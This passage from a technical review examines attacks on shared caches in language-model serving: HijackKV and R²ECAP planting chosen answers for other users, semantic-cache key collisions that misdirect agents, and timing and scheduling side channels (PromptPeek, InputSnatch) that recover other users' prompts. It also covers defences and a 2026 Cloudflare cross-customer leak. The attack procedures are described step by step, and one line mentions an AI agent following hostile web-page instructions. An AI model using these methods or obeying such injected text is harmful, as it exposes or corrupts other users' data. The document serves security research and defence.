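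Filtering out sensitive words would be a weaker protection. *CachePrune* proposes that the server mark tokens such as names and account numbers and never share their vectors between users. In the strictest setting, the server shares only system prompts and public material. A filter that looked only at the tokens would block the vectors for "Sato" but approve those for the handbook page, which contain the trace. According to *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, *CachePrune* also considers how much a segment depends on its context. That might catch some of these cases, but no one has published a test of it on the name leak.

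Processing a text alone is easy for documents that exist before anyone asks about them, but harder for text that the model writes during a conversation. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* describes LAG, a system that keeps the vectors of a model's final answer so that later requests can build on it. The model computed those vectors after the user's question and its own reasoning, and they are useful partly because they reflect both. Running the answer through the model again without the question and reasoning would remove the traces of the user's question, but also much of what made the vectors useful.

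## Planted text that changes what other users are told

In the name leak, one user's words accidentally left traces in a document's stored vectors and reached another user's answer. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues showed that an ordinary customer can do this on purpose. In their HijackKV attack, the customer sends a chosen text followed by a document that others are likely to need, and the server stores the document's vectors. When a later user asks about the same document, the model gives an answthat the attacker picked, even though the attacker's text isn't in that user's prompt.

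### Changing an answer and learning a secret

HijackKV is an attack on integrity because it changes information that someone else relies on, whereas an attack on confidentiality gives the attacker information they should not have. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between what a cache returns and what it reveals.

When users share a cache, an attack can reveal the victim's context or change the victim's answer, depending on whose request reads whose vectors. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated both in *BlockJack*, using a hardware fault that makes one request read another request's cache block. When the attacker's request read the victim's block, a question about flu got an answer about the victim's stage 2 lung cancer. All seven models they tested disclosed the victim's context in this way. In the other direction, a victim's question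 about crushing chest pain got an answer suited to mild pain after a meal, because the request read the attacker's block. Across 248 medical scenarios, between 5.2% and 41.1% of the answers recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the victim's question, depending on the model tested and on which other model graded the answers.

Wang and colleagues simulated the fault in most of these tests. When they induced it in real memory chips, the disclosure attack worked in three of ten campaigns and the attack that altered answers worked in eight of ten.

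Attacks through reused documents don't need such a fault, and they also work in both directions. In HijackKV, the attacker's request fills the cache and the victim's request reads it, whereas in the name leak the victim's request came first. The reader gets less than in *BlockJack*, however, because the cache holds only the vectors of a document that followed the other person's words.

### Why an exact match protects the user

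Zhang and colleagues explain with two definitions why their attack works on position-independent caching and fails on prefix caching. Let X be a new prompt and X̃ a token sequence whose vectors the server has stored. A prefix hit occurs if the first S tokens are the same:

X₁:S = X̃₁:S

The stored keys and values for these S tokens are then the same as those the model would compute from the new prompt. The attacker cannot add anything, because any text they wrote would also have to be in the victim's prompt.

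A position-independent hit requires only that some stretch of the new prompt matches some stretch of the stored text:

Xa:b = X̃m:n

Suppose the attacker puts 32 tokens in front of a 200-token document, and the victim puts a 10-token instruction in front of the same document. The document occupies positions 33 to 232 in the attacker's prompt and 11 to 210 in the victim's. Because the document's tokens match, the server reuses the vectors computed for the attacker's prompt. These generally differ from the vectors the victim's own prompt would have produced, because the model computed them after the attacker's 32 tokens. Zhang and colleagues rely here on a result by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost always produce different internal states.

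They conclude that prefix caching is secure, which holds for this attack provided that the server compares prompts reliably and nobody alters what it has stored. Wu and colleagues found that several serving engines, including vLLM, did not compare prompts reliably because they computed prompt fingerprints with fast hash functions that were not built to resist deliberate collisions. The team found a malicious system prompt with the same fingerprint as a harmless one in about 30 minutes on two processor cores, at a cost of roughly five cents. The server then used the malicious prompt's vectors for later requests. vLLM has since fixed the flaw by offering random starting values and a stronger hash function.

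Faulty memory can break the second condition. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) consider an attacker who flips a single bit in the stored values of a shared system prompt. Every later request that starts with the same prompt then uses the damaged copy.

Other attacks require write access to the cache. Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, overwrote part of the cache for an answer about espresso with vectors from a text about the life of stars. The answer changed topic in 64 of 324 runs, and only when they overwrote every layer. A HijackKV attacker does not need write access, because the server itself computes and stores the harmful vectors.

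### Preparing a document

The attacker prepares the attack on a private copy of the model. They choose a document, a question that the document answers, and a wrong answer. A program then searches for a prefix that makes the wrong answer likely. For each candidate, it computes the document's vectors with the prefix in front, discards the prefix's vectors, and measures how likely the model is to give the wrong answer using the remaining ones. The result is usually a short string of unrelated words and symbols, 32 tokens long in the main tests. The attacker then sends the prefix and document to the real service as an ordinary request.

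The attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will ask, but not the exact wording. When Zhang and colleagues rephrased each question in five ways, the attack still produced the attacker's chosen answer 94% of the time.

Choosing the document is harder, because the server has probably already stored clean vectors for a very popular one, and few people will ever ask about an obscure one. So the attack suits moderately shared material, such as project documents, code files, or the instruction files that software agents load. If the document is already in the cache, the attacker has to pick another or wait until the server drops it.

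### How often the planted answer appeared

Zhang and colleagues' main test used 200 questions from each of four collections, two on general knowledge (HotpotQA and SQuAD) and two on medicine (MedQA and PubMedQA). They used a language model to generate a plausible wrong answer to each question. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B, and assumed the attacker had a copy of the same model. The planted vectors covered 30% of the victim's context. The server either reused all of them or recomputed 10%, choosing which tokens to recompute at random or by the rules of EPIC or CacheBlend.

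They report an average success rate of 94% in a single attempt. In their results table, this is the average share of answers that changed in any way. The model gave the exact answer the attacker chose in about 90% of cases. This stricter figure is better evidence that the attacker controlled the answer, because reusing vectors can change answers without any attack. For example, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 73% to 58% when it reused harmless vectors and recomputed none of them.

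Zhang and colleagues then made conditions harder for the attacker, using Llama-3.1-8B and HotpotQA. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model produced the chosen answer:

| Condition | No recomputation | Random tokens | *EPIC* rule | CacheBlend rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 100 | 94 | 85 | 89 |
| Planted vectors cover 10% of the context | 81 | 61 | 53 | 71 |
| Server recomputes half the reused tokens | – | 31 | 49 | 38 |
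| 1,024 tokens of unrelated text before the question | 63 | 48 | 58 | 52 |
| 2,048 tokens of unrelated text before the question | 48 | 46 | 48 | 46 |

The paper describes the second row as a 10% hit rate, meaning that a tenth of the victim's context came from the planted cache, not that one request in ten found it. The last two rows imitate a longer conversation, in which the user discusses something else before asking the question. The attack is weaker in all these conditions but still succeeds often enough to matter.

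For the *EPIC* column, Zhang and colleagues used that system's rule for choosing which tokens to recompute, but applied it to vectors computed after the attacker's prefix. *EPIC* itself processes each document alone, so the prefix would not have affected its vectors. The researchers acknowledge that the attack is less applicable to services that process documents separately.

The researchers also planted prefixes in front of shared files of coding instructions to make the model begin its code with nonsense. This worked in 95.5% of cases on average, and the rate stayed above 90% even when they made the model's choice of words much more random.

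An attacker without a copy of the service's model can prepare the prefix on a different one. Prefixes made with Llama-3.1-8B changed about 75% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers, but produced the chosen answer in only 37% of cases. Among smaller models, the chosen answer appeared in about 44% of cases on Llama-3.2-3B, 16% on Llama-3.2-1B and 11% on Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that prefixes transfer poorly to less capable models, but Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B were about equally accurate on the questions. Belonging to the same family as the attacker's model may matter more, although the low rate on Llama-3.2-1B shows that it is not enough.

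### Deleting or recomputing the planted vectors

A filter that checks the victim's prompt finds nothing wrong with it. The odd-looking prefix is in the attacker's request, where a filter might catch it, but Zhang and colleagues report no test of this.

They tested two defences that delete suspicious cache entries. One, CachePrune, is unrelated to the proposal of the same name for sharing caches safely. Even when these defences deleted half the cache, the attack succeeded 79% of the time. With ordinary compression methods, it succeeded 97% of the time, because those methods keep the entries that most influence the answer, and the attacker has optimized the planted entries to be influential.

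Recomputation works better but uses more compute. When the server recomputed the fifth of the tokens that the user's question attended to most, the attack succeeded 49.5% of the time. Recomputing four fifths lowered that to 13%, but took about 3.5 times as much computation and gave up most of the benefit of reuse. Attackers can prepare by simulating recomputation while they search for a prefix, which raised their success rate by up to 19%.

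Zhang and colleagues also propose that a server recompute some of the cached vectors and refuse to reuse the cache if the difference is too large. The threshold may be hard to set. Any text in front of a passage can change its keys and values considerably, so harmless vectors from another user's prompt might also fail the check. Computing each document's vectors alone, the remedy for the name leak, avoids this problem because the attacker's prefix then cannot affect them.

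### Reasoning that the server has deleted

That remedy is harder to apply to LAG, which reuses the vectors of a model's earlier answers. LAG deletes the reasoning that preceded an answer, but the answer's vectors still reflect it. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, Zhu, Jung and Szyller of Aalto University describe R²ECAP, an attack that exploits this.

The attacker chats with the model until it produces reasoning that changes a condition of a question and so reaches a wrong answer, followed by a short response that gives only that answer. The server deletes the reasoning and stores the response with its vectors. When another user asks a related question, the server retrieves those vectors and places them in the model's context.

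As in HijackKV, the victim's prompt contains nothing the attacker wrote. R²ECAP also needs no gibberish prefix or access to the model's weights, because the model itself writes the misleading reasoning during an ordinary chat. However, the stored response contains the wrong answer, whereas the document in HijackKV is harmless, so some of the effect could come from the visible text. To check, Zhu and colleagues also computed the vectors of the same response without the reasoning before it. For all three models and all three sets of tasks, the attack succeeded more often with the vectors computed after the reasoning, so the deleted reasoning had an effect of its own.

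The tasks came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and two collections of programming problems. The models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. When the victim asked exactly the question the attacker had prepared for, R²ECAP succeeded in 40% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks, and HijackKV in 2% to 68%. R²ECAP did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. These results suggest that the 94% from the original experiments does not hold for every kind of task, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different and the prefix search was slightly shorter than the original one.

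The researchers measured these rates on caches they built directly from the two texts. They separately tested whether an attacker could get a model to write such a pair. Their search produced two texts of satisfactory quality within 20 model calls in 94% of 90 trials.

With retrieval, where the victim asked a different but related question, the success rate fell to between 16% and 46%. These figures probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice, for two reasons. First, according to the paper, the researchers filled the store only with poisoned examples, while a real store would also contain legitimate answers that could be retrieved instead. Second, on GPQA, where the rate was 20% to 24%, a model can pick the attacker's option by mistake. A model that gets 35% of the questions right and spreads its errors evenly across the other three options would choose any particular wrong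 one about 22% of the time. The programming results, at up to 46%, are more convincing because the model would rarely make the same specific change to a program by accident.

A widely used prompt-injection detector flagged only 1% of the stored responses. This is unsurprising, since it looks for hostile instructions and the responses mostly just contain mistakes. Zhu and colleagues recommend that servers also inspect the prompt and the reasoning before storing anything computed from them.

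### From influence to disclosure

HijackKV and R²ECAP both carry information from one user's request into another user's answer through vectors alone. This makes the name leak more plausible, because it shows that the model can act on text that is no longer in its context. But the attackers in these studies chose the information themselves. Someone looking for a secret has to recover what another person wrote, and that person has not optimized their words to survive in the cache.

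In a side experiment closer to this situation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the optimized prefix with plain sentences. A direct instruction to give the chosen wrong answer produced it in 17.5% of cases, a false passage of about 100 tokens did so in 23.5%, and a random prefix never did. Ordinary language in front of a document can therefore influence later answers, though much less reliably than optimized text. However, these sentences addressed the question the victim was about to ask, whereas a patient's remark in front of a company handbook would usually be unrelated to the next user's question.

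Zhu and colleagues measured how specific the influence is. They wrote pairs of texts identical except for one value, such as a number, and put each in front of the same passage, which mentioned neither value. They transferred the difference between the two resulting sets of vectors into the model's reading of the passage and asked a question. In 83 of 96 pairs, the model's preference shifted toward the value in the deleted text. On average, replacing one value with the other about doubled the odds that the model assigned to the new one.

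The effect was much weaker on the tasks that most resemble asking for a secret. In direct retrieval, the preference moved the right way in 11 of 16 pairs, and the odds rose by only about a quarter. If each pair had moved in a random direction, at least 11 would have moved the right way about one time in ten. The researchers also knew both candidate values and could read the model's exact probabilities, while a customer of a chat service sees only the written answer.

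The vectors may well contain more than these answers reveal, but a customer cannot read them directly. Neither HijackKV nor R²ECAP tests whether a model can be made to repeat the text that came before a stored document or answer, so neither gives a recovery rate to compare with the 35 names out of 100.

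## What an ordinary customer can learn from cache hits

A customer of a server with prefix caching can find out whether somebody else recently sent a particular text by sending the same text and timing the reply. The reply arrives sooner if the server reuses cached vectors. An attacker who does this ignores what the model writes and usually requests only one token. The customer can't carry out an injection attack, in which the model reads another user's vectors and puts their content into words, because the server reuses vectors only for text that the customer has just sent.

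Each of these requests, called a probe, answers one yes-or-no question about a text the attacker supplies, so the attacker can learn a secret this way only by guessing it first.

### How much time a hit saves

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate the saving for a single token. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token, and an A100 GPU can perform 312 trillion per second, so computing the token takes at least

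2 × 7 × 10⁹ / (312 × 10¹²) s ≈ 0.045 ms

If a token's vectors are in the cache, the GPU only has to load half a megabyte from its memory, which takes about 0.00035 ms. Computing the vectors takes an estimated 0.45 ms per token for a 70-billion-parameter model. A hit on one 16-token block therefore saves about 7 ms, and a hit on a 10,000-token document saves 4.5 seconds.

Small time savings are hard to detect on a busy server. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the strength of the signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) served Llama-3.1-8B under loads from light to heavy. A hit on 2,048 tokens saved 20 to 40 ms, while requests waited in the queue for seconds. When results from all loads were combined, their classifier could not distinguish hits from misses at 2,048 tokens but almost always could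 at 16,384.

The attacker can also reliably test for a given text only once. The probe adds that text to the cache, so a second probe will hit whether or not anyone else sent it.

### Extending a known beginning

An attacker who knows how a prompt begins can try to extend it one token at a time. Song and colleagues did this to a chatbot's secret system prompt. Their server ran SGLang, an open-source engine that matches prompts token by token, and the attacker was on the same local network. The attack repeats four steps:

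1. The attacker sends the chatbot an ordinary message. The chatbot puts its system prompt in front, and the server caches both.
2. The attacker sends the server the part recovered so far plus one guessed token, and times the reply.
3. The attacker times the same text with a rare token at the end, which is almost certainly wrong, and compares the two times.
4. The attacker sends 15 unrelated requests, which push everything out of the cache in about five seconds.

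A single comparison accepted 88% of right guesses and 10% of wrong ones. With ten comparisons per guess, those rates were 99% and 0.3%. A language model trained on similar system prompts proposed the guesses. The attack recovered tokens with a success rate of 89%, using an average of 5.6 guesses per token and 20 requests per guess, or about 111 requests per token.

Even so, most of each prompt stayed secret. On the half of the 200 prompts where it worked best, the attack recovered 11.6 tokens on average, and the longest passage it recovered was 81 tokens. The attack on a prompt stopped after 80 failed guesses at one position, so a single unusual word could end it.

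The attacker could repeat the measurement only because the chatbot resends its system prompt with every message. Another user's private message may arrive only once, and clearing the cache would delete it. This is one reason Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, thought such attacks were unlikely to threaten real services. In their attempts, they could not reliably detect one additional cached token.

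### Reading the order of replies

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that doesn't depend on precise timing. It uses SGLang's scheduling rule, which first handles the waiting requests with the longest prefix already in the cache.

Suppose the victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has recovered "Imagine you are". The attacker sends a large batch of identical dummy requests ("Imagine you are %"), then several guesses ("Imagine you are a", "Imagine you are an", "Imagine you are the"), then a second batch of dummies. The first dummies occupy the server, so the other requests queue. They also put "Imagine you are %" in the cache, so the waiting dummies match four tokens. The guess ending in "an" also matches four, because the victim's prompt is in the cache. The wrong guesses match only three, so the server moves them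 behind the second batch of dummies. A guess that gets its reply before that batch must be right.

Wu and colleagues tested this with Llama2-13B on a local server. The table shows how many prompts or inputs the attack recovered completely:

| Prompts tested | Whole prompt, nothing known in advance | User's input, template known |
|---|---|---|
| 180 fill-in templates from a marketplace | 56 | 170 |
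| 153 role descriptions | 120 | 151 |
| 1,000 instructions | 899 | 997 |

The paper gives average success rates of 95% for the first task and 99% for the second, but these include partial recoveries. Without prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 81% of all prompts but only 31% of the marketplace prompts, which contained emojis, typos and odd formatting.

An attacker who knows the template needs far fewer guesses. For one template, used to get a body mass index and an exercise plan, 60 guesses were enough to recover the user's gender, age, weight and height. That count doesn't include dummy requests. Each batch of dummies has to exceed the 16 requests that the server handles at once, so a guess sent on its own needs at least 34 dummies, and 60 such guesses take more than 2,000 requests in total.

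Other users also make the attack harder, because their prompts push the victim's out of memory. In one test, the attack recovered shorter passages once there were more than 200 users, who together sent less than one request per second. Wu and colleagues did not try the attack on a public cloud, where the attacker's request might not reach the GPU that holds the victim's cache. A server that handles requests in order of arrival would not leak in this way.

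### Whether blocks of 16 tokens stop the guessing

Luo and colleagues dismissed these attacks because the attacker would have to guess a whole block at once. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000¹⁶ possible 16-token blocks, or about 5 × 10⁸¹.

This count treats every sequence of tokens as equally likely, but an attacker can use a language model to try the most probable blocks first. If the model gives the right block a probability of p, the attacker needs at most 1/p guesses, because at most 1/p blocks can be that probable. For a 16-token block, the limit is 2¹⁶ = 65,536 guesses if the model gives each token a probability of one half, and about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ if it gives each token one eighth. An attacker may therefore be able to guess stock phrases, but not original prose.

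Song and colleagues simulated their attack on servers that share cached text only in units of several tokens. The attack recovered 91.5% of tokens when the unit was a single token, 81.0% when it was two, 67.5% when it was three and 49.0% when it was four. They did not test larger units, but with units of 16 tokens the attack would probably recover very little free text.

Forms can leave an attacker with few possibilities to guess. If the attacker knows everything in a block except an age between 18 and 90 and one of two genders, only 146 possibilities remain. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this in *InputSnatch*, using vLLM with 16-token blocks and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They imitated a medical service that inserts six answers into a fixed prompt, including age, gender, earlier diseases and symptoms. The attacker knew the fixed prompt and guessed one field after another,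 using combinations that are common in real conversations between doctors and patients.

For prompts of 800 tokens, the attacker could tell from the reply time exactly how many blocks matched in 86% of cases and which fields matched in 97%. The attack recovered the exact diseases in 62% of cases, the exact symptoms in 13.5% and the complete input in 12.5%. The prompt layout made the attack easier, because the service padded long fields to a fixed length and each field began in a new block. The experiment still refutes the claim that 16-token blocks make guessing infeasible in general, although they do protect free text, as far as anyone has shown.

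Block size also varies between services. SGLang matches single tokens, while Zheng and colleagues give 64 tokens for DeepSeek and 128 for OpenAI.

If the attacker already has the text, the size of the blocks hardly matters. Song and colleagues built a document summarizer on DeepSeek's commercial service that sent all users' requests through one account, as such applications commonly do. The attacker had 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and tried to find out which ones the victim had uploaded. By treating any reply within two seconds as a cache hit, the attacker identified 89% of the uploaded documents, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Such an attack could reveal which takeover a law firm is working on, although it doesn't recover any text.

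### What commercial services shared

Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers for caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared the reply times for 250 of these second prompts with those for 250 entirely new prompts. They reported caching only if the probability of seeing a difference that large without caching was below 10⁻⁸.

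Tests detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, unrelated customers shared a cache: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this sharing was found in an embedding model, not a chat model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organization, as both companies had stated.

The signal was clear for long prompts but disappeared as the matching part became shorter. The audit therefore shows that an attacker could have checked whether another user had sent a long text the attacker already knew, but it doesn't show that anyone could have read strangers' messages.

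Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations. By November 2026, according to Sun and Xiao, providers had restricted sharing to a single account, which may be an organization, a workspace or a project. This restriction doesn't protect the customers of a reseller that sends everyone's requests through one account. It also leaves a company's prompts open to probes by anyone who steals its access key, or by an AI agent that follows hostile instructions from a web page.

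### Caches that store finished answers

A semantic response cache can leak more, because a probe doesn't have to match the victim's words. It only has to come close in meaning, which the server judges from the vectors that an embedding model computes for the two questions. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

sim(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

If a stored question has the vector (3, 4) and a new one has (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. GPTCache, an open-source cache of this kind, has a default threshold of 0.8, so the server would return the stored answer. A question with the vector (5, 0) would score 0.6, and the server would pass it to the model.

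A cache hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so an attacker can easily tell them apart by timing the response. On a hit, the attacker also receives an answer that the model wrote for another user, and the answer may repeat details from that user's question.

Song and colleagues used only the response delay. Their attacker wanted to know whether a named person had a particular illness. The victim asked, in varying words, for help with a meeting about the patient's treatment, and also sent four other requests. Over 500 rounds, a single probe detected 81.4% of the requests that combined the right name with the right illness, and five differently worded probes detected 95.4%.

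False alarms are a bigger problem than the average rate of 5.6% suggests. With five probes, a request about the right person but a different illness set off a false alarm 15.2% of the time. Suppose the attacker checks whether Alice has asked about each of ten illnesses, and she has asked about one. The attack will probably find it, but on average it will also flag one or two of the other nine. The illnesses in the test had little to do with each other, and similar ones would be harder to tell apart.

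Zheng and colleagues also attacked the semantic cache of a legal advice service and recovered the meaning of users' questions in 43% to 100% of cases, depending on the setting.

To prevent such leaks, Song and colleagues replace names, telephone numbers and similar details with placeholders before the cache compares questions, then restore the original details in the answer. This added about 6 ms to a reply that took 140 ms. They measured the delay but not how well the method stops the attack.

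### Planting an answer

In January 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that an attacker can use a semantic cache to change the answers other users receive. They call this a key collision attack because two unrelated prompts have nearly the same vector, which the cache uses as its key.

The attacker picks a question that others are likely to ask and writes a prompt that will produce a harmful answer. A program then searches for a suffix that brings the prompt's vector close to the question's while keeping the text reasonably natural. The program can use a public embedding model instead of the service's own. The attacker sends the prompt and suffix as an ordinary request, and the server stores the answer. When a victim asks the question, the vectors match and the victim gets the stored answer.

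In tests with 4,185 malicious prompts, the attack had a hit rate of 86%. In a second experiment, it made AI agents reuse the wrong tool commands, with a hit rate of 90.6%. In a case study, it caused a financial agent to place an order its user had not intended. As with HijackKV, the attacker needs no write access and learns nothing about the victim.

The researchers argue that this weakness is built into semantic caching. An ordinary hash function gives very different results for similar inputs, which makes collisions hard to construct, whereas a semantic cache is useful only if similar questions get similar keys. They support this with a lower bound. If a stored answer is returned for a share h of all questions and is correct for a share c, then

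P(wrong answer | hit) ≥ 1 − c/h

An answer that is correct for 2% of questions but returned for 5% must be wrong in at least 60% of hits. If the server returns it for only 2%, this minimum error rate is zero. The formula therefore doesn't prove that a strict cache has to make mistakes, and the evidence for an inherent weakness comes mostly from the experiments.

### Separate caches and salts

The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect this to preserve much of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. *CachePrune* argues the opposite, citing a collection of search questions with retrieved passages in which users had written only 8.8% of the prompt. Both can be right, because the loss depends on whether customers mostly repeat their own text or each other's. In one of Sun and Xiao's tests,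 a server that shared its cache only within accounts kept 94.5% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing.

In vLLM, an operator can keep customers' caches separate on shared machines by adding a different salt to each customer's block fingerprints. Sun and Xiao report that vLLM, SGLang and Fireworks all let a client restrict reuse, down to a single request. A salt protects a customer only if an attacker can neither guess nor choose it. A reseller also has to set a separate salt for each of its users, because the provider sees them all as one account.

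The drawback is that the server computes and stores shared text once per customer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's cache takes up 320 KiB per token, so a 2,000-token system prompt takes up 625 MiB. Storing a separate copy for each of 100 customers would take about 61 GiB.

### Sharing everything except the secrets

*CachePrune*, published in May 2026 by a team that includes several of PromptPeek's designers, tries to avoid this drawback. After each reply, a detector marks the sensitive tokens, and the server shares only the passages between them that are at least 128 tokens long and depend little on the surrounding text. The server recomputes a quarter of the tokens in each reused passage.

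The researchers measured the time to the first token with Mistral-7B on three datasets:

| Dataset | Tokens reused | With CachePrune | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER (research papers) | 83% | 273 ms | 797 ms |
| NarrativeQA (stories and scripts) | 56% | 705 ms | 1,675 ms |
| QMSum (meeting transcripts) | 95% | 342 ms | 1,554 ms |

Replies therefore started 2.4 to 4.5 times as fast, while quality scores fell by at most 0.02, from 0.30 to 0.28 in one case. A real service would probably see a smaller speedup, because each test request followed a near copy of itself that differed only in the sensitive details. The baseline was also a server that reuses nothing between requests, rather than one that keeps a separate cache for each customer.

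In a simulated attack with unlimited probes, none of the marked tokens leaked directly, but the attacker could still infer 2.2% of them exactly, and the meaning of 6.4%, from the surrounding text. Tokens that the detector misses are not protected this way. Because unmarked text still produces hits, an attacker may also be able to confirm that somebody has uploaded a particular contract, even if the names in it stay hidden.

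### Hiding the hit

A server can also share everything and hide the sharing. Sun and Xiao's system, built on vLLM, uses the cached vectors but holds back the reply until it would have been ready without them. The customer doesn't get a faster reply because of another customer's text, but the GPU is free to do other work during the delay.

An attack's score runs from 0, for guessing, to 1, for certainty. Without protection, the classifier scored up to 0.98. With protection, it scored at most 0.07, so an attacker would be right about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. One version of the system kept 98% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing and added at most a quarter of a second to the 90th-percentile wait for the first token.

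*Mirage* (2026) instead disguises the timing only after it detects the typical pattern of many guesses that share a beginning and then diverge. This may stop an attacker who is reconstructing a prompt token by token, but it would probably come too late against someone who has a complete document and needs only one probe.

Delaying the reply doesn't hide a cache hit if the service also reports how many tokens came from its cache. When Gu and colleagues tested DeepSeek, they found no measurable difference in reply times, but the service listed the cached tokens in each response. DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate, so a customer couldn't use those numbers to learn about anyone else. On a server that shares its cache between users, an attacker could use them to detect a hit without timing the reply. Sun and Xiao therefore report and bill a hidden hit as though the server had computed every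 token.

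## The 2026 Cloudflare leak of other customers' text

In the attacks described so far, researchers played both the attacker and the victim. Between August 27 and September 9, 2026, the model GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare's commercial service Workers AI gave 155 responses that contained text from other customers' requests, apparently without any attack. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), published on October 26, traces the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the engine that ran the model.

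Workers AI runs open models on Cloudflare's own GPUs and charges developers by the token. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is meant for AI coding agents, which often build up very long prompts. Cloudflare lists the model's context window, the longest text it can handle at once, as 1,048,576 tokens. All 155 responses were to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens.

### Memory that keeps its old contents

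Cloudflare runs prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* that the prefill machine computes the prompt's cache and sends it to the decode machine by RDMA, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. The decode machine sets memory aside for the cache and generates the answer from it.

The server divides this memory into pages, which are similar to vLLM's blocks. Like vLLM, it doesn't erase them when a request ends, which saves time because the next request normally overwrites the old contents. According to Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, hundreds of requests read and write pages of the same physical cache, so a page can soon pass from one customer to another.

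Suppose each page holds four tokens. Anna's prompt has twelve tokens and fills three pages. After her request ends, the server assigns the same pages to Boris, whose prompt also has twelve tokens:

| Page | After Anna's request | After a normal transfer for Boris | After the faulty transfer for Boris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna's tokens 1–4 | Boris's tokens 1–4 | A placeholder |
| 2 | Anna's tokens 5–8 | Boris's tokens 5–8 | Anna's tokens 5–8 |
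| 3 | Anna's tokens 9–12 | Boris's tokens 9–12 | Anna's tokens 9–12 |

Leaving the pages unerased is safe only if the prefill machine fills every page that the decode machine later reads, but at Cloudflare it sometimes filled only one of them.

### A prompt too long for the cache

The cache on the prefill machines had room for 681,280 tokens, or 65% of the context window, probably because the model's weights and the cache share the same memory. For the previous version, GLM-5.2, Cloudflare had compressed the weights to 4 bits on the decode machines but kept them at 8 bits for prefill, where the 4-bit version was slower. The weights took about 88 GB per GPU at 8 bits and 52 GB at 4 bits. If Cloudflare ran GLM-5.3 the same way, the 8-bit weights left much less room for the cache on its prefill machines. vLLM also had trouble fitting the full window, which its *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1*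 (2026) describes as impossible on the hardware in question until a new method moved part of the cache out of the GPU.

A cache smaller than the context window need not be dangerous, because the server can refuse prompts that don't fit. Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch and expected SGLang to return an error. The accounts by Cornelißen and Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) together give this sequence:

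1. SGLang found that the prompt was too long, marked the request as rejected and replaced the prompt with a one-token placeholder.
2. A later check tested whether the request had finished, but not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request went ahead.
3. The prefill machine wrote a single page.
4. The decode machine read all the pages it had reserved for the full prompt. The others still contained vectors from earlier requests.
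5. The customer received a fluent answer with the status code 200, which means success.

For example, a prompt of 700,000 tokens would need 10,938 pages of 64 tokens each. The prefill machine would have filled one of them and left the other 10,937 with their old contents.

### How the model came to use those pages

During decode, the server gives the model a list of pages, and the model uses the keys and values on them as its context. These vectors aren't labeled by customer, so attention works the same way on Anna's as on Boris's.

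The placeholder could hardly compete with so many leftover entries. In ordinary attention, even a placeholder with a score of 10 would get only 3% of the weight if 699,999 leftover entries each had a score of zero:

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 699,999) ≈ 0.03

The customer's prompt apparently did not affect the answer. SGLang had replaced it with the placeholder before prefill, so the model never computed keys and values for that prompt. The model continued from whatever context was in the pages, which may have been a mix of several people's text.

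Each page holds consecutive tokens, and a long earlier request could have left many pages that still made sense together, which may explain why the patchwork produced fluent text. An SGLang user had encountered the same bug on July 6, seven weeks before the launch, and reported it as garbage output. The pages left on that user's server may have been less coherent, though Cornelißen does not explain the difference. Nobody seems to have realized at the time that the garbage could be someone else's prompt.

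### What the tests had missed

Cloudflare's tests before launch checked status codes, streaming and speed, but not whether the answers were right. A request with this fault would have passed, because the server returned a success code and a normal stream of text. The server should have returned an error for any prompt above the limit, so a success code for such a prompt indicated a fault.

A tester could probably have exposed the problem by putting a code word near the beginning of a 700,000-token prompt and asking the model to repeat it. At Cloudflare's price of $1.40 per million input tokens, this would cost a customer about a dollar.

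Cloudflare had also built a check to stop requests from reading the wrong pages. Each page gets a tag that changes whenever the server reassigns the page, and the server records which tags each request should find. If a tag doesn't match during decode, the server aborts the request. In tests on a medium-sized model, the check changed throughput and delay by less than 1%. Operators switch it on separately for each deployment.

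Even with this check on, the server might not have stopped the leak. The pages had been properly reassigned to the new request, so their tags would presumably have matched. The leak occurred because the new request's vectors had not been written to those pages. To catch this, a server has to check what is on a page as well as which request owns it.

### Discovery and disclosure

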